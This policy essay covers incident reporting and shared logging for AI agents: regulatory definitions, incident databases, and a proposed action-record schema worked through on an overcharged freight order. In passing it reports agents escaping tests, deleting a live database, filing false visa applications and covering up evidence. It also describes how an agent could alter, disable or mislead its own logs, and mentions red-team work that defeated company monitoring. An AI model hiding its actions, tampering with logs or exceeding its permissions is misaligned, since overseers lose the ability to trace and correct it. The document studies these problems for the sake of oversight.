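A threshold based on harm makes reporting depend partly on luck. Two agents can escape from a test in the same way, but only the one that reaches a hospital's systems causes a reportable incident. Under the guidance that NIST and the two security agencies published in October 2026, a control incident instead occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not any outsider is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look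 much like a control incident.

This definition is hard to apply because it excludes cases in which an attacker was the primary cause. Suppose B's agent in the freight order overcharged A. If it did so because someone had hidden instructions in a price list, that would be a security incident. If there were no such instructions and the agent bypassed B's controls to overcharge A, it could be a control incident. B can't tell which it was until it has read the log, so it may have to report the incident before it knows how to classify it.

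The White House task force has taken a broader and vaguer approach. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, it declared that notification was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues point out that it did not say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. A few days later, the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Firms therefore had a duty to report before they had a reporting form, roughly as happened when derivatives reporting began.

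None of the state laws would help the furniture maker. They apply to developers of the most advanced models, and B and C only use AI or provide services to those who do. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should base its rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead of how much computing power went into its model. They also want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see how people use it.

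### Incident databases and what they count

Several organisations collect incidents from public sources, with different ideas of what to count.

| Database | What one record stands for | Fields about how an agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, linked to all the public reports about it | Some, in optional classifications |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard, drawn from groups of news articles | Not required |
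| Agent Incident Registry | An event, a campaign or a separate vulnerability, linked to evidence | Required, with a code for unknown values |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has also proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 fields, seven of which are mandatory. Governments could use it to compare incidents across borders, but because it covers all kinds of AI, it has little room for details such as an agent's tools and permissions.

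The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. Its monitor classes *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) as a hazard. The event was a government order, and no AI system had harmed anyone. According to the entry, a direct order based on security concerns is more than background information. This choice is defensible, but it means that the monitor's total includes events that were not actions by agents.

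*The Agent Incident Registry* records more about agents. To build it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a permanent code, a link to a source and a quotation that supports it. Other fields cover the agent's autonomy and capabilities, how the failure began, what followed, and which safeguards existed.

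The registry also separates realised harm from harm that was only demonstrated. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in 2025, which counts as realised. EchoLeak, the flaw researchers found in Microsoft's assistant, counts as demonstrated because no source documents a customer who lost anything.

This distinction greatly affects the share of records that involve realised harm. Overall, the share is 38% (184 of 487). Only five of the 285 records that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involve realised harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers published another 500 demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall by about half, even if agents had become no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

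The reliability of the labels is harder to judge. One person assigned or settled the first labels, and a second reviewer checked every record with those labels in view. Because the second review was not independent, Kumar and colleagues give no rate of agreement between the two. Two trade reports written by the same bank have a similar problem. The registry marks 113 records, almost a quarter, as cases where people could reasonably dispute the AI's role, for example whether an agent acted or a person acted on its advice. Depending on how those cases are settled, the share of agent actions that caused harm ranges from 27% to 42%.

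A good schema also can't record facts that nobody disclosed. Kumar and colleagues omitted financial losses, the agent's level of access and the performance of safeguards from their analysis because too few sources mentioned them, though an investigator would want these fields. The registry at least marks such values as missing.

The two databases could record the visa applications differently. Under the registry's rules, the 20 applications would probably make one record, of an agent that failed without any attacker. They caused realised harm only if a false form in a government inbox counts as a consequence. The OECD's monitor might file them as a hazard. A supervisor who added up the two databases could count the event twice, because they don't share an incident code.

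Reports of security incidents need still more detail. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report should contain when someone attacks an agent. Beyond what Ezell and colleagues asked for, the list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, how it delegated authority and what it exchanged with other agents. Memory records matter because an attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's memory that takes effect months later. By then, a company that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum may have deleted the evidence.

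### A working example from finance

EU banks, insurers and investment firms already report serious IT failures and cyberattacks under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A firm classifies an incident as major using set criteria, such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the loss of data. It must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one, with the cause, about a month later.

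These stages mean a company need not finish investigating an incident before reporting it. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website with health statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared early findings instead of waiting until its internal investigation was complete. A rule like DORA's would have required it to send a short notice to a named authority within a day, and allowed it to explain the cause later.

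DORA's forms identify each firm by its LEI, but each firm assigns its own reference code to the incident. If a cloud provider's failure disrupts 30 banks, supervisors may receive 30 reports with 30 codes and have to group them by provider and time, unless they let the provider file a combined report. Separate reports do help a supervisor notice when 29 of the provider's customers report a failure and the thirtieth does not, and ask that customer why.

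ESMA first included these reports in its annual review of data quality in the sixth edition, which covers 2025. ESMA uses the same kinds of checks and follow-up across its datasets, but no automatic check can confirm that a firm found the right cause of an incident, so someone has to examine the evidence.

### Proposals for wider duties, and the objections

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such laws would apply to most of the cases above, since the agents were usually being tested. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan fixes, authorities would check that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with other companies. To encourage early and candid reports,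 governments would try out safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection for what it discloses.

The main objection to wider duties is also that companies would need protection. Hoefer points out that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from it what the company knew and when. Companies may respond by investigating less or by having lawyers write the reports. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its own work. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A safe harbour could reduce the problem, but one that was too generous would leave people like the furniture maker without the evidence to recover a loss.

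The number of reports is another concern. If one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged contained a near miss, that company alone would produce 920 reports. METR's visits to OpenAI took about 18 person-days of work, so the same effort for every report would take one person some 75 years. Most near misses would need far less, but the example supports GovAI's choice to reserve independent investigations for serious cases. The rest could go on a short form with a few fixed fields. Derivatives regulators began with long forms for everything, and the CFTC could not load the data.

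A central collection of incident reports would also attract attackers, because it would describe weaknesses that companies may not have fixed. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of leaks and of attacks on the reporting system. The risk would be lower if companies sent the authority only a brief notice and were required to preserve the full logs themselves.

GovAI's proposals on preserving data and tracing agents would be useful even without a wider duty to report. The State Department could have looked for applications from agents, and Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it saw the attack.

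## What a shared record of agent actions would contain

Authorities can trace an agent only if someone records the right facts when it acts. The schema below lists the minimum facts needed. It is inferred from the history of trade reporting and from recent agent incidents. It is not an existing standard, and nobody has tested it in use.

### Four questions and twelve fields

An authority that looks into an agent's action has to answer four questions:

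1. Who was responsible for the agent?
2. What did the agent do, and what was the result?
3. Who gave it the authority to act, and within what limits?
4. What else did the same agent or model do?

A field belongs in the schema only if the authority needs it to answer one of these questions. The first US swap rules had no such test, and dealers left many of the required fields empty.

| Field | Meaning | Needed to find out |
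|---|---|---|
| Shared action identifier | The code that every organisation involved records for this action | What happened |
| Record version | 1 for the original, 2 for the first correction, and so on | What happened |
| Recorded by | LEI of the organisation that wrote this record | What happened, and by whose account |
| Other organisation | LEI of the organisation that received the request | What happened, and who else should have a record |
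| Type of action | One of eight values | What happened |
| Time | Universal time, to the second | What happened |
| Outcome | Succeeded, failed, refused or unknown, with no default | What happened |
| Deployer | LEI of the organisation on whose behalf the agent acted | Who was responsible |
| Authority | Code of the mandate, a separate record of who allowed what | Whose authority |
| Preceding action | Identifier of the action that led to this one | Whose authority |
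| Agent instance | Code for one running copy of the agent | What else it did |
| Model and software version | Exact versions of the model and the program around it | What else it did |

The core record omits amounts because most agent actions involve no money. An extension for purchases and payments adds the currency and the total, including tax and fees.

Some organisations cannot fill in every field. For example, C, the payment service in the freight order, does not know which model runs B's booking agent. The schema therefore allows three codes in place of a value: not applicable, unknown to the recorder, and withheld. Only the deployer has to supply the model version and the preceding action.

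The test excludes prompts, reasoning traces, model settings and computing costs. Investigators may want these after a serious incident, but a company can keep them in its own files, and investigators can use the shared record to identify which file to request. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logs that reveal tampering, also leaves out reasoning traces. These traces differ between model providers and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them.

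A list of log fields can also be too short. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organisations, in which each log entry records the requesting agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's input. An investigator could use these fields to find an agent's other actions. The entry leaves out the action's result and the limits of the agent's permission, even though the design checks permission before it lets a request through.

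### Identifying organisations, models and agents

An LEI names the deployer, but LEIs are public, so anyone can copy B's code into a request. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digital credential that lets a computer check that the sender really represents the organisation. The Internet-Draft *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) explains that an LEI in an agent's signed identity document shows that the document's issuer has named a real legal entity as the owner. If a vLEI is tied to the agent, the entity itself holds a credential for it, and further credentials can show which person authorised the agent. When the checking service is unavailable, the result is "indeterminate", and nobody may count it as valid.

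There is little evidence that companies use the vLEI for agents. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, Kech (2026) describes a tool that lets a customer check during a call whether a voice agent belongs to the company it names, but calls it "a prototype, not a deployed product". Kech runs the Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF), which has an interest in wider use of the LEI. The schema therefore requires the plain LEI and treats the vLEI as optional proof. A small haulier without an LEI could instead give its national business number and the name of the register. A private person could use a pseudonym that the agent's provider can trace.

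The version field lets an authority group failures with the same cause, so Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version. For now an outsider has to trust the deployer's statement of the version because, according to Kech, methods for recognising a model from its own network are still being researched and are not yet in production. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds hashes of the agent's program, its tools and any add-on packages. If B's hashes changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, an investigator would know that B altered something but not what it altered.

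The instance code has to distinguish copies of the same agent so that investigators can attribute each action to one of them, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The deployer's software should assign the code, because agents that choose their own names can cause confusion, as METR found with "PHASEONE".

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) warns that an industry-wide identity standard for agents could take a long time, because an agent combines several programs that keep changing. It suggests that companies can establish who controls an agent and what it may do in the meantime. The instance code fits that advice. Because B's LEI appears in the same record, the code needs to be unique only within B.

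### Recording authority

The authority field contains a code that points to a mandate, which lists the person or organisation that issued it, the agent that received it, the permitted type of action, any limit, the expiry date, and the earlier mandate it came from. The mandate is similar to GLEIF's proposed Agent Mandate Credential, which a finance director could use to authorise an agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount for a set period. The payment service would check the credential before paying. GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's fields or decided whether an agent may pass its authority to another agent.

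With a mandate code, an authority can add up actions that look harmless individually. Suppose the manager's €2,000 limit covers the whole delivery, and the agent makes two payments of €1,500 through different services. Each service records only one payment, which is below the limit. An authority that searches both services' records for the mandate code finds that the payments total €3,000.

A mandate needs a new code whenever its terms change. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked applicants' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents followed an outdated policy and demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The team then made the system record which policy version each decision relied on.

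### Why the action needs its own code

The same project provides the best available evidence for including a shared identifier. The agents' tools kept logs, but the entries did not contain the applicant's case number, so an auditor could not reliably trace a rejected application to the searches and checks behind it. After the team added the case number to every tool call, internal auditors could use it to reconstruct the whole chain.

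Guda and colleagues were describing their own system, and they do not report how many cases auditors could reconstruct before and after the change. The system also belonged to a single institution, which could make all of its tools use its number. A, B and C have no common manager who could require this.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses a system that anchors records to a ledger that no single organisation controls. The ledger makes records hard to alter, but it does not show which of them describe the same event.

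Before the companies can share a code, they have to agree on what counts as one action. In this schema, an action is one request that an agent sends to another organisation, or one change it makes in its deployer's systems. If an agent clicks 30 times to fill in a web form and then submits it, the submission is the action. Without this definition, B might record 31 actions and C only one. Banks and central counterparties had the same problem when one side reported a thousand futures trades and the other reported a single position.

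### Who creates the shared action identifier

The identifier can have the same structure as the UTI, with the creator's LEI followed by a value the creator never reuses. The rule for choosing the creator can be much shorter than the UTI's 13 questions, because every request has a sender, whereas two firms agree a swap together and neither obviously comes first.

1. If the request repeats an earlier one, it keeps the earlier identifier.
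2. Otherwise, the deployer of the agent that sends the request creates the identifier and includes it in the request.
3. If the deployer cannot or will not do so, a platform that passes the request on creates it and tells both sides.
4. If the request still arrives without an identifier, the receiver creates one and returns it with the reply.
5. If nobody created one at the time, an investigator who later connects the records assigns one and marks it as provisional.

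If an action ends up with two identifiers, both sides keep the one that comes from the earlier step.

The UTI rules also pass the task along in this way, telling firms to go on to the next question if the organisation that should create the code is unable or unwilling (Regulatory Oversight Committee, 2024). The committee's answers to firms' questions show that even a careful rule can leave details unclear. More than seven years after the UTI guidance appeared, the committee explained that digits come before letters when firms sort their reversed LEIs. It also published a fixed order of countries by reporting deadline so that firms would not have to work out time zones and deadlines for each trade. The rule for agent actions avoids both problems because it does not depend on sorting or on any country's law.

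W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, already spreads a common code in a similar way. The first program that handles a request without a trace code creates one, and later programs pass it on. But the code covers a whole task, and a service may replace it with a new one to protect privacy.

The shared action identifier reveals less to other companies than the trace code and delegation chain that Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose. B and C already know about the payment, and only B records which action came before it. An investigator can still work back from C to B to A.

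### Retries, sub-agents, copies and missing logs

Suppose B's software asks C to charge A €2,400, gets no reply within ten seconds and sends the request again. Both requests carry the same identifier, so C can recognise the repeat and charge A once. If C charges twice anyway, two successful payments appear under one identifier, which is plainly an error. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, similarly includes a request code in the log so that investigators can recognise retries.

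The case is harder if the agent itself sees an error message and writes a new tool call. B's software cannot always tell whether the agent means to repeat the payment or make another one. It is safer to give the new call its own identifier and record the failed attempt as the preceding action. An investigator then sees two linked requests for the same amount and knows to ask about them.

If B's booking agent hands the payment to a sub-agent, the handover and the payment are separate actions, each with its own identifier. The sub-agent has its own instance code, and the record of its payment lists the handover as the preceding action. A search for payments still finds only one. The sub-agent can use the booking agent's mandate or a narrower one derived from it, so the record works whichever approach GLEIF chooses.

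If agents create their own identifiers, copies of an agent can give the same identifier to different actions. Suppose 50 copies start from the saved state of an agent that has just created identifier 500. Each copy may then use 501 for a different payment. Random identifiers might not prevent this, because the copies may also share the state of their random number generator. Software outside the copied agents therefore has to issue the identifiers.

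If C keeps no log, B's record still names C as the other organisation. An investigator knows whom to ask and can look for the payment in A's bank statement. If B keeps no log and sends no identifier, C creates an identifier and records what it knows about the sender. If neither company records the payment, the schema cannot help an investigator trace it.

Someone could also misuse the identifier by copying it from another request. W3C warns that attackers can forge trace codes to make unrelated requests look related. C can block the simplest version of this by rejecting a new identifier that begins with the LEI of anyone other than the sender or the platform it came through.

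### The freight order with three separate logs

On Wednesday 7 October 2026, A's agent books two deliveries with B. It accepts €1,950 for the four pallets to Milan, within the manager's €2,000 limit, and €2,400 for a larger load to Turin. On Monday the manager finds two charges of €2,400. In this version of the example, the three companies have these entries:

| Log | First entry | Second entry |
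|---|---|---|
| A (local time) | 16:04:50, accepted "MIL express", 1.950,00 | 16:04:51, accepted "TUR", 2.400,00 |
| B (universal time) | 14:05:09, charge sent, job 8813, 1950 | 14:05:09, charge sent, job 8814, 2400 |
| C (universal time, cents) | 14:05:11, A's account, 240000 | 14:05:11, A's account, 240000 |

Local time was two hours ahead of universal time, and 240000 cents is €2,400. Converting the formats is a nuisance, but the main difficulty is that two explanations remain afterwards. Something may have gone wrong with the Milan request, so that C charged €2,400 instead of €1,950. Or C may have correctly charged for Turin, then repeated that charge and never charged for Milan, in which case B has yet to receive its money for Milan. In both cases A has paid €450 too much so far.

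### The same order with the schema

The table shows three records of the Milan delivery. Single letters stand in for the companies' LEIs.

| Field | A's record of the acceptance | B's record of the payment | C's record of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared action identifier | A-71Q4 | B-9KX2 | B-9KX2 |
| Record version | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded by | A | B | C |
| Other organisation | B | C | C |
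| Type of action | Agree | Pay | Pay |
| Time | 14:04:50 | 14:05:09 | 14:05:11 |
| Outcome | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Deployer | A | B | B |
| Authority | A-M55 | A-M56 | A-M56 |
| Preceding action | B-9KW7, B's offer | A-71Q4 | Unknown to recorder |
| Agent instance | a-logistics-17 | b-booking-204 | b-booking-204 |
| Model and software version | Model P 3.1, agent 12 | Model Q 5.0, agent 8 | Unknown to recorder |
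| Amount (extension) | EUR 1,950.00 | EUR 1,950.00 | EUR 2,400.00 |

The Turin payment has a different identifier, B-9KX3, in both B's and C's logs, so C did not charge for Turin twice. The problem is the Milan payment, which B recorded as €1,950 and C as €2,400.

The payment record lists the acceptance as its preceding action. In that acceptance, A's agent agreed to €1,950, and mandate A-M56 allowed B to charge exactly that sum. A-M56 derives from A-M55, in which the manager allowed A's agent to spend up to €2,000. If C had looked up the limit in A-M56, it could have refused the charge.

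The records do not show whether B asked for too much or C took too much. An investigator now knows to ask both companies for the original request, B-9KX2. B's saved copy shows a request for €2,400. B finds that its pricing program added a €450 express surcharge after its software had written the log entry.

### The correction and the refund

On Tuesday, B issues version 2 of its payment record, changing the amount to €2,400. The identifier stays the same, as a UTI does after a correction, and version 1 remains in the log. B's record now matches C's, but the payment is still €450 more than the mandate allowed, so a match between two records does not show that anyone authorised the action.

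B then refunds €450 through C. The refund is a new action, so it gets a new identifier, B-9M31, and its record lists B-9KX2 as the preceding action. Subtracting the refund from the payment gives €1,950, the agreed price. If B had instead changed the payment record from €2,400 to €1,950 in both logs, neither log would show the overcharge or the refund.

### From action records to an incident report

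Suppose A reports the overcharge to an authority. The report can be short if it contains an incident code, A's LEI, the two action identifiers, B's LEI and a description of the harm. The authority can use the identifiers to ask B and C to preserve and hand over particular records, so nobody has to search either company's full logs.

Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can already include a conversation code, which lets the company find the logs. A shared action identifier would make this possible across several companies' logs.

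The authority can also start from the fault and look for other customers it affected. The faulty surcharge came from version 8 of B's agent software. A search for payments by that version that exceeded their mandates might find 60 other customers, most of whom have not noticed. The search needs both the version field and the mandate code, because neither would find the overcharges alone.

The identifiers would also help remove duplicate reports. To build the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues looked for matching identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same company and date, and similar titles. A curator then reviewed every proposed link. If A and B both report the overcharge and list B-9KX2, a computer can group the two reports immediately.

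A break-in like the one at Hugging Face involves far too many actions to list on a form. A report on an incident that large could instead identify the records by the agents' instance codes and the start and end times, and attach the full list as a file.

### A fixed list of action types will age

The eight types in the schema are read, change, send, agree, pay, delegate, run and other. "Change" covers creating, altering or deleting data, and "run" covers computer code and physical machines. Agents will do things nobody has in mind today, so any such list will eventually fit their actions badly.

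A longer list would go out of date sooner. Suppose a standard has 200 detailed types, and agents begin to rent time on laboratory robots. Companies would have to log the rentals as "other" or as the closest type until the standards body changed the list and everyone updated their software. With the short list, they could log a rental as an "agree" action from the first day. Laboratories could later write an extension that adds the robot, the hours and the experiment. Software that doesn't support the extension could still read the core, which shows who agreed to what, and when.

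*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar division. Its core may gain fields but never loses any, and the additions for particular subjects have their own version numbers. A badly designed core field therefore stays forever, which is another reason to keep the core small.

Extensions can also recreate the inconsistency they are meant to avoid. If hauliers, hotels and banks each write their own payment extension, one might include tax in the amount and another might leave it out. A public register could prevent most of this by allowing only one extension per subject and forbidding extensions from redefining core fields. The share of actions recorded as "other" would show when the core needs a new action type.

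### The risk of standardising too early

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that frameworks for governing agents start to become outdated before organisations adopt them. Hood's draft is a small example. Its first version put the owner's code in a header of every request, but its second, from October 2026, withdraws that design. If a regulator had required the header, companies would now have to maintain a feature that its designer had abandoned.

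Setting a standard late also creates more work. In the identity-checking project, the team had to change every tool's interface so that it could carry the case number. If each change takes two days, a company with 40 tools would need 80 days of work now, but 800 if it waited until it had 400 tools. AI coding tools probably make such changes less work than they were for banks in 2014, but companies would still have to agree on the change and test it with their partners.

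The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easy they are to fix. A useless field wastes some storage until companies stop filling it in, and a program can convert dates from an awkward format. But nobody can reliably add an identifier to millions of old records if companies never recorded it. This favours settling the identifiers, the time and the unit of action early, and leaving the extensions and the technology for digital credentials until companies have more experience.

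The definition of a single action is the part most likely to be wrong. It works for payments and messages but fits badly when an agent adjusts a vehicle's course ten times a second. A trial with a few companies in different industries would expose such cases before a law fixed the definition.

### What AI can recover from mixed logs

Capable AI weakens the case for a detailed common format. A current model could probably quickly write most of the conversion rules the CFTC needed for its dealers' formats. It could also work out from context that C records cents, that A uses local time, and that "MIL" means Milan. A standard for agents can therefore be less strict about layout than EMIR Refit.

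A model cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the logs. The three separate freight logs fit both explanations of the €2,400 charges equally well, so even a perfect reader could only guess which was correct. The problem grows with the number of similar actions. If B sent C 200 identical charges in an hour and the logs did not preserve their order, someone who matched B's records to C's at random would get one of the 200 pairs right on average.

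The European Central Bank's researchers met a similar limit when they tried to pair the unpaired trade reports without the trade code, and they succeeded with very few. A current model would probably handle wrong dates and odd spellings better, but it could not pair a report if the other firm never sent one.

More recent evidence comes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where AI agents could read most of the transcripts but could not get action times that the transcripts left out. All of the transcripts came from one company, so the case provides little evidence of how well AI can connect logs from several companies.

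Researchers could measure how well a model links records without shared identifiers by removing the identifiers from logs that have them and asking the model to reconnect the records. Even a very good result might not be enough for routine use. If companies' agents made ten million payments a day and the model linked 99.9% of them correctly, it would get 10,000 wrong each day, and some of those errors would lead investigators to blame the wrong company. The model would also need to read large parts of every company's logs, whereas an investigator with a shared identifier can ask each company for a single record.

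## How agent records would be checked, held and used

A trade repository can safely reject a faulty report because the bank still has the contract and can send a corrected one. But the record of an agent's action may be its only trace, so logging software should keep every record and flag the faulty ones. Software can also check a record before the agent acts, which is impossible with trade reports, and can hold back a payment until any errors in the record are fixed.

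### When each check would run

No law or standard yet prescribes a full set of checks for agent records. The table shows a possible set for the schema in the previous section, with the layers in roughly the same order as in trade reporting.

| When | Who checks | What they check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The deployer's software | Required fields, allowed values, a new identifier, a mandate that has not expired | It holds back payments and deletions, and flags other actions |
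| When the request arrives | The receiver's software | Who created the identifier, whether the mandate covers the action and the amount, whether the request is a repeat | It refuses the request and records the refusal |
| When the reply returns | The deployer's software | Whether the outcome and amount agree with the deployer's record | It flags the record and alerts a person |
| Overnight | Both companies | Each side's list of identifiers and amounts against the other's | Both get a list of the differences |
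| During an inquiry | The authority | Unusual values, signs of alteration, records from other sources | It questions the companies |

In the freight order, the second check would have prevented the overcharge, because the mandate allowed B to charge only €1,950. If C had skipped that check, the third would have caught the error within seconds, because C's reply would have confirmed a payment of €2,400 while B's record showed €1,950.

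After the overnight comparison, both companies could have one business day to look into the differences. The company whose record is wrong would then add a corrected version within seven business days, the CFTC's limit for swap reports. That is too long if money or personal data has gone to the wrong place, so a company that notices this should tell the other the same day.

Sometimes the companies will disagree about what happened. A may insist, for example, that its agent never accepted the price. Both records should then stay unchanged and be marked as disputed until someone settles the question. Fining companies for every unmatched record would work badly, because B could most easily avoid the fine by copying C's figure. If companies also record where each corrected value came from, an authority can tell whether B copied the value or checked it for itself.

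The companies also have to keep the records long enough. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months, twice the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act. The payment card industry already requires 12 months, with the latest three immediately available. Six months can be too short. Anthropic contacted the US State Department about five months after its model filed the first false visa application. Under a six-month limit, the department would have had only a few weeks left to save its own logs.

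### What a sealed log proves

Hash chains, signatures and receipts protect a record once it exists. They do not ensure that the record is accurate or reveal actions that nobody recorded.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with the latest hash stored elsewhere | Nobody has changed or removed the earlier records since then | Whether every action got a record |
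| Digital signature | Someone with the company's key signed this exact text | Whether the text is true, and whether a thief had the key |
| Receipt from a transparency log | The record existed by a certain time | Whether it was correct at that time |
| Attestation | Which software produced the record, and in what configuration | Whether that software had a fault |
| Signed receipt from the other company | The other company confirmed these details | Whether anyone had authorised the action |

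B's first record of the Milan payment, for example, showed €1,950 when B had asked C for €2,400. B could have chained, signed and registered that record within a second, and the amount would still have been wrong. Attestation, in which a computer supplies signed evidence about the software it is running, would only have confirmed that B was using its faulty version 8.

A signed receipt from C would have helped more. If C's reply had contained the identifier, the amount and C's signature, B's own log would have held proof of a €2,400 payment. B could not have forged that receipt, and C could not later have denied it.

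Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn against relying on a single transparency log where its operator might be compromised, because such an operator could show one history to B and another to an investigator. They propose registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree. Registration also reduces privacy, because even a bare hash reveals that something happened at a certain time. A competitor could count B's registrations to see how busy B was. B could hide this by registering one hash an hour for all of that hour's records, but it could then change any of them until the hour was up.

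Deleting personal data is also difficult, because removing a record breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal details in a separate file and put only their hash in the chain. If B mixes a long random number into each hash, it can later delete both the details and the number without breaking the chain. Nobody can then recover the amount by trying every price up to €10,000. However, data protection authorities may not always treat the remaining hash as anonymous.

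### When an agent can change its own log

An agent with enough access to its deployer's computers can alter its own log, whereas a swap cannot alter the reports about it. The agent might delete or disguise entries, switch off the logging program, or act through another program that nobody logs. It could also write text that misleads an AI system that later reads the log. An agent could damage the log without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old entries to free up disk space.

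In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe their AI systems as critical to security, because AIs have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The same month, METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat it and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week test at Anthropic, published in March, also found several. Most companies that use agents have far less security expertise than OpenAI or Anthropic, so their logs are probably easier to tamper with.

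One defence is to separate the agent from the recorder. The program that carries out the agent's tool calls can write and sign each record, while the agent has neither the signing key nor permission to edit the log. This works only for actions that go through that program.

A record kept by the receiving party covers some of the remaining cases. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. To hide a payment, B's agent would then have to alter both B's log and C's, and C's is on another company's computers, behind that company's defences. C also has reason to keep an accurate record, because it may have to prove that it took the right sum.

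The receiver does not know why the agent acted, and it may be dishonest or keep no useful logs. It may also be the victim of a break-in, as Hugging Face was, although Hugging Face's logs survived. If an agent acts only inside its deployer's systems, there is no outside receiver. The second record can then sit in a database that the agent cannot administer, which protects it from the agent but not from the deployer.

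These limits suggest that receivers should be required to keep only the short core record for each request that comes with an action identifier, leaving prompts and reasoning to the deployer. A small web shop could do this with ordinary software.

### Estimating what both logs missed

Two separate logs can also be used to estimate how many actions neither company recorded. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

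Suppose A's agents send requests to B for a month. A's log contains 900 of them, B's log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. A therefore recorded 720 of the 800 actions in B's log, or 90%. If A recorded the same share of all the actions, its 900 records are 90% of the total:

900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

By the same reasoning, B recorded 80% of the actions. The two logs together contain 980 different actions (900 + 800 − 720), so about 20 are in neither. With numbers like these, chance alone would rarely move the estimated total by more than about ten either way.

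The calculation assumes independence, meaning that an action missing from A's log is no more likely than any other to be missing from B's. That assumption can fail in several ways:

- **A shared blind spot.** Suppose the agents sent another 100 requests through a channel that neither company logs. The true total is 1,100, but the two logs look exactly the same and the estimate is still 1,000. An agent that deliberately hides an action from both companies has the same effect.
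- **Some actions are easier to miss.** Suppose both companies record all of 500 large payments, but each records a random half of 500 small ones. Each log has 750 payments and 625 appear in both, which gives an estimate of 900 instead of 1,000. Separate calculations for large and small payments give 500 each, which is correct.
- **Companies log different things.** If A records mainly successful requests and B mainly failed ones, few actions appear in both logs, and the estimate is too high.

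Bad identifiers cause errors too. If a fault garbles the identifiers of 36 of the 720 shared actions, only 684 appear to be shared and the estimated total rises to 1,053. The two logs would seem to hold 1,016 different actions, so investigators would look for about 37 missing actions instead of 20. The method therefore depends on the shared action identifier and works best as an early warning. A low estimate of what is missing is reassuring only if the two companies use different logging software and the agent controls neither log.

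### Comparing every record or only a sample

EU firms said reconciling derivatives reports cost them more than sending the second report. For agent records, most of the cost would probably come from paying people to follow up differences, because computers can compare identifiers cheaply. If companies exchange ten million payments a day and 0.1% of the records differ, people have to investigate 10,000 differences every day.

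Checking a random sample takes far less work. Suppose 2% of the payments in C's log are missing from B's. The chance that all 150 payments in a random sample from C's log also appear in B's is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the sample will include at least one missing payment about 95% of the time. The result is about the same whether C's log has ten thousand payments or ten million.

| Share of records missing | Chance that a sample of 150 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
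|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | About 150 |
| 1% | 78% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 14% | About 3,000 |

The authority has to draw the sample from C's log and look for the same payments in B's, because a sample from B's log cannot include records missing from it. If B knew which payments the authority had chosen, it could add the missing records before the authority checked. Both companies should therefore send the authority a hash of the day's log before they learn which payments are in the sample.

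Sampling can show whether a company's logging works, but it is unlikely to catch one particular action. If an agent hides a single theft among a million payments, a sample of 150 payments has a 0.015% chance of including it. Companies could compare all records of large payments, deletions and access to sensitive systems, and only a sample of the rest. The authority could then require a full comparison from any company whose sample had too many gaps.

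### The case for a central repository

Derivatives regulators chose databases that hold every report. The best argument for doing the same with agent records is that some dangers, like Archegos's total position, are visible only when records from many companies are combined. For example, one faulty version of an agent might overcharge two customers at each of 300 companies, and none of the companies would see a pattern.

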